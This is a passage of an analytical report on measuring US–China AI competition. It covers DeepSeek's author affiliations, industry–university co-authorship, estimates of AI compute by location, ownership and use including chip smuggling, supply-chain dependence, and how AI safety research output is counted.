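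### DeepSeek's authors

DeepSeek names the contributors to its reports, and two studies have traced their careers, so it is possible to check how well publication records describe a frontier developer.

Zegart and Johnston used OpenAlex to look up the 223 people credited as authors on five DeepSeek papers from January 2024 to early 2025. In June 2026, the Hoover Institution published an update that added the reports on V3.2 and V4, bringing the total to 356 authors. Of the 271 whose affiliations are known, 145 (53.5%) have only ever had Chinese affiliations, compared with 111 of 201 (55.2%) in the first study.

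The update has no affiliation for 85 of the 356 authors. The share who had spent their careers in China would be 65% if all 85 had done so and 41% if none had. The true share seems closer to 65%. In the first study, the authors with no recorded institution had published very little, which suggests they were junior staff, and Times Higher Education describes a team of students and recent graduates from Chinese universities.

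OpenAlex also appears to have confused some of the authors with other people. Chinese researchers often share the same name when it is written in Latin letters. Zegart and Johnston's data show DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving back and forth between China and the United States several times, whereas Times Higher Education describes him as a Zhejiang University graduate who favours hiring from Chinese universities. The American institutions on their list include Pfizer, Amgen and Boston Children's Hospital, which are unlikely employers for a language-model engineer. Augustyn (2026), in *Significant errors in author information*, told the OpenAlex user group about a similar case, in which the database appeared to have merged one paper's author with a biomedical researcher.

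Comparing the two studies provides another check on the affiliation data. The first found 31 people who had signed all five papers it covered, and the update found 31 who had signed all seven. Anyone who signed all seven must have signed the first five, so these should be the same 31 people. In 2025, 14 of them had only Chinese affiliations on record, but in 2026 only ten did. Four of them might have taken up posts abroad within a year while still signing DeepSeek's papers, but more likely the database had attached somebody else's work to their names.

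An author counts as trained and employed only in China if every address on record is Chinese, so one wrong foreign address removes them from the group. The true share of such authors is therefore probably above 53.5%, and the share with American experience is probably below the 80 of 271 reported in the update.

In its policy conclusions, the Hoover Institution sees two problems for the United States: American institutions train researchers who then leave, and China produces frontier researchers who never come to America. Errors of this kind weaken the evidence for the first problem and strengthen it for the second.

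The number of authors also overstates the number of researchers. The V3 report lists 197 authors, of whom 148 worked only in research and engineering, 30 in data annotation, 17 in business and compliance, and two in mixed roles. DeepSeek's first paper had 86 authors and named another 53 people, mostly data annotators, but did not list them as authors. Forty of those 53 became authors on later papers, so part of the team's apparent growth from 86 to 197 comes from a change in who counts as an author.

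### What an analyst could have seen before 2025

The chip maker Nvidia lost 17% of its market value, or about $600 billion, as investors reacted to DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025. By then, DeepSeek had already published four of the papers that Zegart and Johnston analysed.

| Paper | Date | Authors | Performance according to DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM | January 2024 | 86 | Better than Meta's Llama 2 70B |
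| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 156 | Among the best open models, for 42.5% less training cost than its predecessor |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | June 2024 | 39 | Comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on coding |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 197 | Comparable to leading closed models |

On a co-authorship map of institutions, DeepSeek would have appeared only as an isolated point, if at all. It had released all four papers as preprints, and the National Science Board's statistics leave out working papers. In OpenAlex, the four papers would have been among the roughly 258,000 AI publications that Stanford HAI counts for 2024. On a map of countries, they would have added four domestic papers to China's total and no international links.

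A network of people would have been more useful. It would have shown at least 31 people who signed all four papers within a year, in a group that soon grew to well over a hundred. That overlap is unusual enough to attract attention, and it would have revealed a large, stable team. Their earlier papers would also have linked them to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Peking University and Tsinghua, where the largest numbers of them had been affiliated. The network would not have shown whether the team's models were any good.

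Citation records hardly distinguished the leading team, at OpenAI, from the DeepSeek team trying to catch up. Zegart and Johnston compare DeepSeek's authors with the 265 people behind OpenAI's o1, the strongest reasoning model when DeepSeek published its V3 report. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations and an h-index of 7, meaning seven papers with at least seven citations each. The median o1 author had 338 citations and an h-index of 6. Zegart and Johnston reasonably conclude that DeepSeek's researchers were less inexperienced than the press had assumed.

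After R1, the median number of citations per DeepSeek author rose from 249 to 681. Some of the increase came from new people joining the pool, but the Hoover Institution attributes part of it to other researchers quickly taking up DeepSeek's 2025 work. That part of the increase followed DeepSeek's success, so it could not have helped predict it.

The best evidence available in 2024 was the benchmark results DeepSeek reported in its papers. Someone who read the June paper and ran the model could have known that a Chinese company was close to the American leaders in coding. That is easy to say in hindsight, but many companies compare their models favourably with GPT-4, and an analyst who relied on publication data could not have known which to believe.

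### Companies that still write with universities

Companies still take part in joint research. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, studied all 20,549 papers from the main programmes of AAAI and IJCAI, two large AI conferences, between 2010 and 2023. Of these, 1,919 (9.3%) had both a company and an academic institution among the authors' affiliations.

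Publishers' databases often lack these papers or their authors' affiliations, so Yamauchi and Katsurai extracted the affiliations from the PDFs. They classified each institution as academic or industrial, spending about 35 hours resolving doubtful cases by hand. They define joint papers broadly, counting government laboratories, hospitals and non-profits as academic. One author with both an academic and an industrial employer is enough to make a paper joint.

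The share of joint papers rose from about 2018 to 2020–2021, then fell until 2023. The large laboratories became more secretive as the share fell, but AAAI and IJCAI also published fewer papers overall, and nothing in the data links the decline to the secrecy.

The companies with the most joint papers are not, for the most part, the ones with the most notable models.

| Company | Joint papers at AAAI and IJCAI, 2010–2023 | Notable models, 2025 |
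|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Research Asia | 612 | Not among the 20 leading organisations |
| Alibaba | 544 | 11 |
| Tencent | 203 | Not among the 20 leading organisations |
| Meta | 98 | 3 |
| Google | 57 | 12 |
| OpenAI | Not among the ten leading companies | 19 |

Alibaba is the important exception, a frontier developer that has written hundreds of papers with universities. Google's figure is low partly because its researchers publish heavily at other conferences, such as NeurIPS. The figures also cover different periods. Even so, it would be hard to identify OpenAI or Anthropic as a leading developer from this network, and Microsoft Research Asia, which is at the top of it, would look more important to frontier development than it is.

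Only five of the 95 notable models of 2025 were collaborations between companies and universities. Companies evidently share a good deal of research with academics but build most of their strongest models alone.

Joint papers may still indicate where companies find their staff. Zhejiang University (321), Tsinghua (303) and Peking University (265) had the most joint papers with industry. Tsinghua and Peking University are also among the most common affiliations of DeepSeek's authors, and Liang studied at Zhejiang. An analyst could have made this list before DeepSeek existed. But all three rank among China's best universities on almost any ranking, so the joint papers may add little to what a recruiter already knows.

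## AI computing power: location, ownership and use

A company can train a powerful model without publishing anything about it, but it needs chips that other companies make, sell, ship and power, which leaves traces in company accounts, customs records and electricity figures. According to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power ("compute") added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself.

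A chip can be located in Malaysia, belong to an American company and train a model for a Chinese one. The country it is counted under therefore depends on whether chips are attributed by location, ownership or use, and estimates of China's share of AI computing power range from about 5% to about 15%.

### The H100-equivalent

AI chips vary so much in speed that a simple count would mean little. Analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100:

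H100-equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second / 1,979 trillion)

The H100 is specified to perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. "8-bit" means the chip stores each number in eight binary digits; using fewer digits makes the arithmetic faster but less exact. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a million TPUv7s as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. If a chip can't do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch uses its 16-bit performance.

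The H100-equivalent measures a chip's speed on paper and ignores memory, software and the connections between chips, which matters most for China. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, so the roughly 1.5 million H20s that Chinese customers bought count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. But the H20 has fast memory, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that it may be better than the H100 at inference, which means running a finished model for users. For that purpose, these H20s could be equivalent to more than 1.5 million H100s. The unit may overstate the performance of Huawei's chips, since few outsiders have tested whether they perform as well as their specifications suggest.

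### From accounts and electricity bills to chips

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, doesn't regularly publish how many it sells. Epoch AI estimates the number from Nvidia's quarterly AI compute revenue, which totaled $111 billion between February and October 2025. It splits the revenue among chip models, mostly based on what Nvidia's managers have told investors, and divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price.

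For the H100 and its successor, the H200, this gives revenue of about $126 billion, or 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each. In late 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, disclosed that the company had sold 4 million outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch used this disclosure in setting its prices, so the comparison is only a partial check. Epoch's full model gives 4.3 million. For the newer Blackwell generation, it gives 2.54 million, compared with Huang's figure of 3 million.

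An error of about 15% is respectable for this kind of work, but it is large compared with the holdings of the smaller owners. A Blackwell chip is worth about 2.5 H100s, so the 460,000 missing Blackwells make 1.15 million H100-equivalents. Subtracting the 300,000 extra H100s and H200s leaves a shortfall of about 850,000. That is only 4% of the world total, which is around 20 million according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, but it is most of what Epoch thinks all Chinese companies together have bought legally.

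Google uses many of its own TPUs, so there are no ordinary sales figures for them. Epoch estimates what Google pays Broadcom, which prepares its designs for manufacture, and divides that by an estimated price per chip to get the number of chips. For Huawei, it relies on analysts' estimates of the number of chips. The American figures therefore rest much more on company accounts than the Chinese ones do.

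Nvidia's revenue also includes sales of chips that are not yet in use. The company records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers, and the chips can then take months to reach a data centre and start running.

Another method starts from electricity. OpenAI has disclosed that its computing capacity drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how to turn this into chips:

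| | H100 | GB200 (Blackwell) |
|---|---|---|
| Server power per chip | 1,275 watts | 1,833 watts |
| With 14% added for other computing equipment | 1,453 watts | 2,090 watts |
| Chips per megawatt | 688 | 478 |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 1 | 2.53 |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | 688 | 1,210 |

Estimates of OpenAI's computing power depend heavily on the mix of chips. Epoch assumes that OpenAI's mix follows Nvidia's sales, with about three H100s or H200s for every two Blackwells at the end of 2025, or 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt. After small adjustments for rounding and reporting errors, Epoch puts OpenAI's capacity at 1,950 megawatts. Multiplying the two gives 1.84 million H100-equivalents, while Epoch's full model, which also includes older chips, gives 1.74 million.

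That figure is the median of a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain quantities. Nine out of ten results lie between 1.25 million and 2.19 million. Part of the spread comes from uncertainty about whether OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts include cooling and other overheads. Epoch considers it 10% likely that they do, in which case the company has fewer chips.

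Epoch checked the result against OpenAI's 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion and, using the hourly price of renting a chip, got 1.64 million chips. For the end of 2024, however, the bill implied 506,000 chips and the electricity 384,000. The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. The figure of 1.4 gigawatts for its power capacity comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for investors. That would be about 75% of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's cloud bill was only about 42% of OpenAI's.

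### Where the chips stand

Epoch's shares of 72% and 10% come from customs records and data on domestic production. Customs records are a crude source for this purpose. The trade-data platform behind OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* uses a goods code for processors and controllers. World imports under that code were $304 billion in 2023, while Nvidia's revenue from AI compute in roughly the same year was $38.9 billion, so most of those imports must have been other chips. Hong Kong was the largest importer because traders re-export so many chips from there, and a chip that passes through Hong Kong on its way to Shenzhen can appear in the import statistics twice.

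The older estimate comes from a list of individual machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI supercomputer as a system that, when it opened, had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading one. It lists about 500 such systems from 2019 to early 2025, found through company announcements, existing lists and web searches. The United States had about 75% of their total performance and China 15%, and Epoch AI gives the same shares for May 2025.

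The list covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. If it covered 15%, the American machines on it made up about 11% of the world total and the foreign ones about 4%, so the list alone would allow any American share from 11% to 96%. The 75% figure therefore depends on the listed machines being typical of the rest, which Pilz and colleagues believe they broadly are. Epoch's customs estimate is good evidence that they were right about the United States, because it uses different data and differs by only three percentage points.

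The two estimates are further apart for China. China's share has been falling, and the customs estimate covers compute added since 2022, while the list includes older machines and stops in 2025. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese cluster data as a lower bound because little is public about China's computing infrastructure. This caveat applies more to the amount of Chinese compute than to China's share, since the list also leaves out most American compute.

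Even a perfect record of chip locations would include chips that are not in use. Crawford (2026), in *Where Are the Chips Now?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter mainland China. On paper, an H200 is about as fast as an H100. If Hong Kong counts as part of China, these chips add about 600,000 H100-equivalents to China's total, even though nobody there can train anything on them. Location also doesn't show whose models a data centre runs. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American infrastructure gives Chinese models a way to reach customers.

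### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, or 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). American companies' total share must be higher than 71%, because other American companies, such as CoreWeave and xAI, also own large numbers of chips.

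Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, about half of China's share by location. The ownership count includes only chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei, which leaves out smaller Chinese chip makers such as Alibaba's T-Head. ChinaTalk's figures for those makers add up to about 200,000 H100-equivalents, or 1% of the world total. The count also leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch estimates at about 3%. Adding both brings China's share to just over 9%, close to the customs estimate, though the two cover different periods and the match may be partly luck.

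Epoch assigns ownership informally. Outside investors jointly own some of the data centres that it credits to a technology company, and a company can own chips in several countries. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of their compute because they rent nearly all of it, but in December 2025 they had two of the five largest fleets in use among American developers.

The share of AI computing power owned by governments and universities has fallen, as has their share of model development. In data from Pilz and colleagues, companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

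### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents (median; 90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million) had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The median would be roughly a third of all the compute in China. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would provide more computing power than legal ones.

Epoch's analysts estimated how many AI chips have been smuggled into China, using evidence from both the exporting and receiving sides. On the export side, allegations in indictments and press investigations total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nine-tenths of this, one against employees of the server maker Supermicro and one concerning Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The analysts lowered the total because some allegations may be false or some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected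 smuggling.

The step from detected chips to all smuggled chips affects the estimate most. Epoch assumes that journalists and prosecutors have detected about 25% of smuggled chips, a figure it bases partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Its median export-side estimate of 530,000 chips therefore implies about 130,000 detected chips, less than half the number in the allegations. From the same number of detected chips, a detection rate of 10% would give 1.3 million smuggled chips and a rate of 80% about 165,000. Epoch considers both rates possible, so the estimate depends heavily on how similar chip smuggling is to tax evasion.

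On the Chinese side, the analysts multiplied the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sold in a year, which could be anything from about 200 to 12,000. They added an estimate for buyers who don't use dealers and got a median of 700,000 chips. The final figure is a weighted average of the two simulations, so its range is narrower than either of theirs. That would be justified if the two sets of errors were independent, but they probably aren't entirely, because both methods draw on some of the same press reports.

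Other estimates are somewhat lower. ChinaTalk estimates 452,000 chips, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million, and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated 140,000 for 2024 alone. Their closeness to Epoch's figure is weaker support than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the think tank's estimate and Epoch borrowed the think tank's method for counting dealers. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro case became public.

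Estimates of chip smuggling are also confusing to compare because they use different units. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips. Epoch's estimate of 660,000 is in H100-equivalents and corresponds to about 466,000 actual chips.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference was all spent on AI servers, it would have bought about 90,000 H100s at $35,000 each, or about 70,000 Blackwells at $45,000 each, equal to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. That many chips through a single route would make a total well above the bottom of Epoch's range quite plausible.

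Smuggling raises China's share of ownership from just over 5% to just over 8%, or to about 13% at the top of the range. The increase matters a good deal for judging whether export controls work, but the United States stays far ahead either way.

### Who uses the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers had for research, training and inference in December 2025:

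| Developer | Compute in use (median, H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, about 31% of the world's 20 million. OpenAI has about 9% of the world total, but Epoch elsewhere estimates its share of the compute already running at 10–15%. The difference may come from chips that companies have bought but not yet installed.

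Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, and its AI laboratory uses perhaps a third of them. The rest run products such as search and advertising or serve outside customers. Nobody outside the company knows the exact split, so the range for Google DeepMind is wide and its place behind OpenAI is uncertain.

The meaning of "use" is also debatable when Microsoft runs an OpenAI model for its own customers. Epoch excludes such compute from OpenAI's total but includes it in Anthropic's, based on how each company pays for it, and estimates that this choice changes a developer's total by around 10–25%.

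So far the data cover only American developers, because Epoch's researchers know that industry better, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains. For China, the nearest equivalent is ChinaTalk's count of all the compute that Chinese organisations can reach:

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
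| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | About 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the world's compute, slightly less than OpenAI and Anthropic use combined. A second ChinaTalk analyst, Nick Corvino, independently estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, although two estimates with such wide ranges could agree by chance.

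Rented compute is the largest and least certain item. ChinaTalk estimated it from known projects, mainly a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves Oracle and TikTok's owner ByteDance, and then multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered projects. The chips in a training run have to exchange data quickly with each other, and they can do that inside one building in Johor while the engineers sit in Beijing. This undermines ChinaTalk's argument that Chinese companies probably can't use rented compute for large training runs because data take too long to travel between China and the foreign data centres. A better reason to doubt that they can is that some of the rented chips are spread over many small contracts.

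| Attribution rule | United States | China | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location, from trade and production data | 72% | About 10% | Added since 2022 | Epoch AI |
| Location, from a list covering 10–20% of the total | About 75% | 15% | Spring 2025 | Pilz and colleagues |
| Ownership, without smuggled chips | 71% (five companies) | Just over 5% | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Ownership, with smuggled chips | 71% (five companies) | Just over 8% | End of 2025 | Epoch AI, adapted |
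| Use | 31% (five developers) | About 14% | About the end of 2025 | Epoch AI; ChinaTalk |

The table's last row can't be used to compare the countries, because the American figure covers only five developers while the Chinese figure covers all users. The rows also overlap. For example, a chip that Oracle owns and ByteDance rents counts as American by ownership and Chinese by use.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, also mixes counting rules. It compares the compute installed in the United States with the compute available to Chinese firms anywhere, so chips that a Chinese firm rents in Texas count on both sides. Rhodium projects that strict enforcement against smuggling and foreign rental, together with an end to H200 sales, would widen the American lead in 2027 from six times to twelve times. Under a looser policy that allows Chinese firms to rent from large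 American cloud companies, the lead would shrink to between three and five times by 2030. Much of the difference between the scenarios in 2027 comes from who may use the chips, since most of the chips would be in the same places.

### Why compute concentrates differently from co-authorship

Unlike co-authorship links, chips are rival goods, which means that a chip used by one user isn't available to others. When Epoch estimates how much compute Google DeepMind has, it has to subtract the chips that Google rents to Anthropic.

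A US rule allows some sales of H200 chips to China, but the exporter must certify that they won't reduce the supply to American customers, including by using up factory capacity. The Washington think tank IFP estimates that the rule could allow sales of up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power that China could make for itself this year. IFP also says the rule doesn't include a method for determining whether a sale reduces American supply.

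Rivalry over AI chips is strongest over months, while factories are running at full capacity. Supply can grow over several years. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

Buying chips also takes far more capital than writing joint papers. In early 2025, the world's leading AI supercomputer, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, and its hardware cost about $7 billion. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading system in 2030 will cost $200 billion if trends continue. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

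Rich AI companies can get richer because good models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips, which help to train the next models. This mechanism differs from the one that concentrates scientific collaboration. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they have much less to spend.

But a lead in chips also wears off quickly. The performance of the leading AI supercomputer has grown about 2.5 times a year. If that continues, a machine that is the world's best today will have 40% of the leader's performance next year, 16% the year after and about 1% in five years. A company that stops buying chips therefore soon falls behind. A network of foreign co-authors loses its value more slowly, because a country that has been at the centre of science for decades can rely on its reputation for some time.

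A government can stop a shipment of chips much more easily than it can stop people from reading a paper. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections between chips, and the United States banned sales of those a year later. Nvidia then introduced the H20, and the United States began requiring a licence for it in April 2025. In all, Chinese customers legally bought foreign chips equivalent to only about 460,000 H100s, less than a tenth of the computing power Google owned at the end of 2025.

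Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of new AI compute, at least on paper, but Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Renting works against this concentration because it lets companies without chips use other people's. It was also the largest gap in the American controls. In November 2026 the US government issued a rule that bars Chinese developers from renting American compute in overseas data centres, and put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist. If the rule works, the number of rented H100-equivalents, which ChinaTalk puts at about a million, should fall, but smuggling and unregistered rental would also become more attractive.

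### The supply chain as a network

The measures that describe co-authorship suit the production of chips better than their distribution. In a production network, the points are companies or countries, and a link means that one supplies the other. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips to other companies' designs, is in the middle. Epoch AI tracks three critical components of AI chips. TSMC supplies two of them, the most advanced silicon wafers and a type of packaging that joins processors to their memory. The third is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor.

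Freeman's idea of betweenness as a potential for control suits published research poorly, but it fits TSMC well because a company that needs advanced wafers can't avoid TSMC. If all the paths from the suppliers of materials to the designers of AI chips run through TSMC, then TSMC can halt the whole trade, and so can a blockade or an earthquake.

The simple formula counts shortest paths and ignores capacity. Suppose two suppliers sell to one factory, which serves three chip designers. All six supplier–designer paths run through the factory. If a second factory opens and deals with the same suppliers and designers, the first is on only half of the shortest paths, even if the second can make only 1% of the chips. An analyst therefore has to weight the links by capacity.

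Chip components can't replace each other. A designer with plenty of wafers but no memory can't produce finished chips, so a network map has to show which inputs each product requires as well as who sells them. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* explains that chip counts alone don't show which part of the supply chain is limiting production. For example, Epoch thinks Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 without access to foreign memory, however many processor factories China builds.

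A country's place in this network depends on the attribution rule, as it does for chips. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, and records both where companies have their headquarters and where production takes place. Switzerland is linked to nine positions through its companies but only one through activity on its territory. Vietnam is linked to one through its companies and four through activity on its territory, including chip assembly and testing. Neither kind of link by itself gives a government control. Switzerland can regulate its companies but not the conditions where their factories operate, and the owners of factories in Vietnam can make their next investment elsewhere.

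A supplier with a small share of trade can still hold a strong position. China supplies just over 5% of the equipment and materials that American chip makers use, but has some 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors, according to Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*. A measure of concentration based on the value of purchases would therefore give China far less weight than one based on how much production would stop if a supplier dropped out.

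Daniel Carey of Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. He used input–output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to model a shock in Taiwan and a break in trade between China and the United States. The tables can capture indirect dependence. If a carmaker spends 2% of its budget on Taiwanese chips and 10% on electronic modules, and the module makers spend 30% of theirs on Taiwanese chips, the carmaker's total exposure is 5% (2% directly and 3% through the modules).

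China's high score probably comes in large part from the size of its electronics industry, which uses chips in phones, appliances and cars. The figure is therefore a poor guide to which country's AI developers would suffer more from a shock in Taiwan. Nvidia's and Google's chips depend on TSMC, so such a shock would cut off most new compute for American companies, whereas export controls would already have denied China many of those chips.

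## AI safety research: how the answer depends on what is counted

Unlike chips, which can be tracked through sales records and electricity bills, AI safety research has to be tracked mostly through its written output. The most systematic count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University. It finds that 21% of AI safety articles published between 2019 and 2024 had authors at American organisations, and 12% had authors at Chinese organisations. China is well ahead in AI papers as a whole.

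Both can be true if researchers in the two countries specialise in different things. But the size of the American lead, and perhaps its existence, depends on which work counts as safety research and where one looks for it.

### Articles by country

| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Share | Growth, 2019–2024 | Share of highly cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 30% |
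| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 2% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 137% | 4% |

ETO's *Documentation* defines "highly cited" articles as the 10% of each year's articles with the most citations. The 1,643 highly cited American articles are 30% of that group, so it has about 5,500 articles. This is consistent with the definition, since there are roughly 56,000 articles in total.

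The American share rises from 21% of all articles to 30% of highly cited ones. More complete records for highly cited articles are a likelier explanation than better American research, because China's share rises too and the ratio of the American share to China's barely changes, from 1.75 to 1.79. The shares of the ten leading countries add up to 57% for all articles and 74% for highly cited ones. Smaller countries and articles without a recorded country make up the rest, although ETO's whole counting inflates both sums.

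ETO includes only articles with an English title or abstract, partly because Chinese policies have made Chinese-language publication data hard to obtain. China would need about 5,000 more articles to match the United States, an increase of 75% over ETO's count. Nobody knows how many articles exist only in Chinese, and ETO advises particular caution with its figures for China.

China is also catching up quickly. If output grew steadily in both countries, the United States published about 2,500 safety articles in 2024 and China published 1,900 to 2,100. China may well have overtaken the United States since.

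Comparing ETO's successive releases is a bad way to follow the trend, however. Two earlier ones, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* and ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, give these shares:

| Years covered | All safety articles | United States | China | United States, highly cited | China, highly cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
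| 2019–2024 | About 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

The apparent halving of the American share in two years is doubtful because the article counts are inconsistent. The earlier release implies 13,500 American articles (30% of 45,000), but the next has only 11,829. The count should have risen, since moving the window forward by a year replaces 2018 with 2024, when American researchers published more.

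In the meantime, according to its *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, ETO had rebuilt its affiliation records, which lowered some publication counts, and dropped the Web of Science, which removed about 7% of all publications. A 7% loss would have brought 13,500 down to about 12,600, so the rebuilt records probably account for much of the remaining drop. Google, one of the three most productive organisations in the 2018–2023 release, came seventh in the next one.

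### How ETO decides what is safety research

There is no journal or standard subject category for AI safety, so ETO wrote its own definition. An article qualifies if its main purpose is to make AI systems work as intended in real use without causing much harm as a side effect. That covers robustness to corrupted or hostile inputs (such as whether a car's camera still recognises a stop sign in fog), explainability, unwanted bias, alignment with human values, and the monitoring and control of AI systems. It leaves out philosophical arguments about what fairness is, most work on privacy, and studies of the research field itself. Public policy papers are less likely to qualify, and one proposing a treaty on advanced AI probably wouldn't.

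ETO's *Documentation* of its database explains how ETO applies its definition to count safety articles. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety research or not. They then developed 83 simple rules, mostly keyword matches, and used them to give provisional labels to the marked articles and 15,000 unmarked ones. Finally, they trained a statistical model on the provisional labels and ran it over all the English-language AI articles in the database.

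When ETO tested the model against labels assigned by its staff, 73% of the articles the model tagged as safety research were correctly tagged, and it found 80% of the actual safety articles. At those rates, about 41,000 of the 56,000 tagged articles would be genuine and the model would have missed about 10,000 more, for a total of about 51,000. The errors nearly cancel out in the total, but they may not for each country.

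The model probably does worse on AI research as a whole than it did in the test. ETO drew the test articles partly from conferences and collections relevant to safety, but it estimates that only about 2% of all AI research is on safety. Of 100,000 AI articles, about 2,000 would then be on safety, and the model would find 1,600 of them. If it also wrongly tagged 1% of the other 98,000, that would add 980 articles, and 38% of all the tagged articles would not be safety research.

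People also disagree about what counts as AI safety research. When other researchers at Georgetown labeled 256 of the articles a second time, their labels matched the originals in 75% of cases. Two people choosing between two labels by coin toss would agree half the time.

### Companies and staff

The ten companies with the most safety articles in 2019–2024 are Google (363), Microsoft (326), IBM (241), Amazon (194), Tencent (162), Alibaba (125), Meta (124), Bosch (93), Nvidia (83) and Baidu (76). OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the top ten, so each has at most 76 articles.

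This fails a validity test for anyone interested in the safety of the most advanced models, because OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier developers with well-known safety teams. The broad definition explains why IBM and Bosch are on the list. Bosch makes car parts, and much of its work is probably on whether AI in vehicles and machines behaves reliably. That is legitimate safety research, but counting it does little to identify who studies deception in language models.

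OpenAI and Anthropic are missing even though ETO's database includes preprints. Some of their work never takes the form of an article, and some of their reports name the company as a group author or list no usable address. Anthropic was also founded only in 2021. A count of articles also gives no extra weight to a small team whose few papers are widely read.

Counting people at dedicated safety organisations gives a different list. A rough 2025 tally, compiled mostly from websites, comes to about 600 full-time technical researchers and 500 people in policy and advocacy. The larger technical teams include the UK government's AI Security Institute (50), Anthropic (40), the model-testing non-profit METR (31), and Google DeepMind (30).

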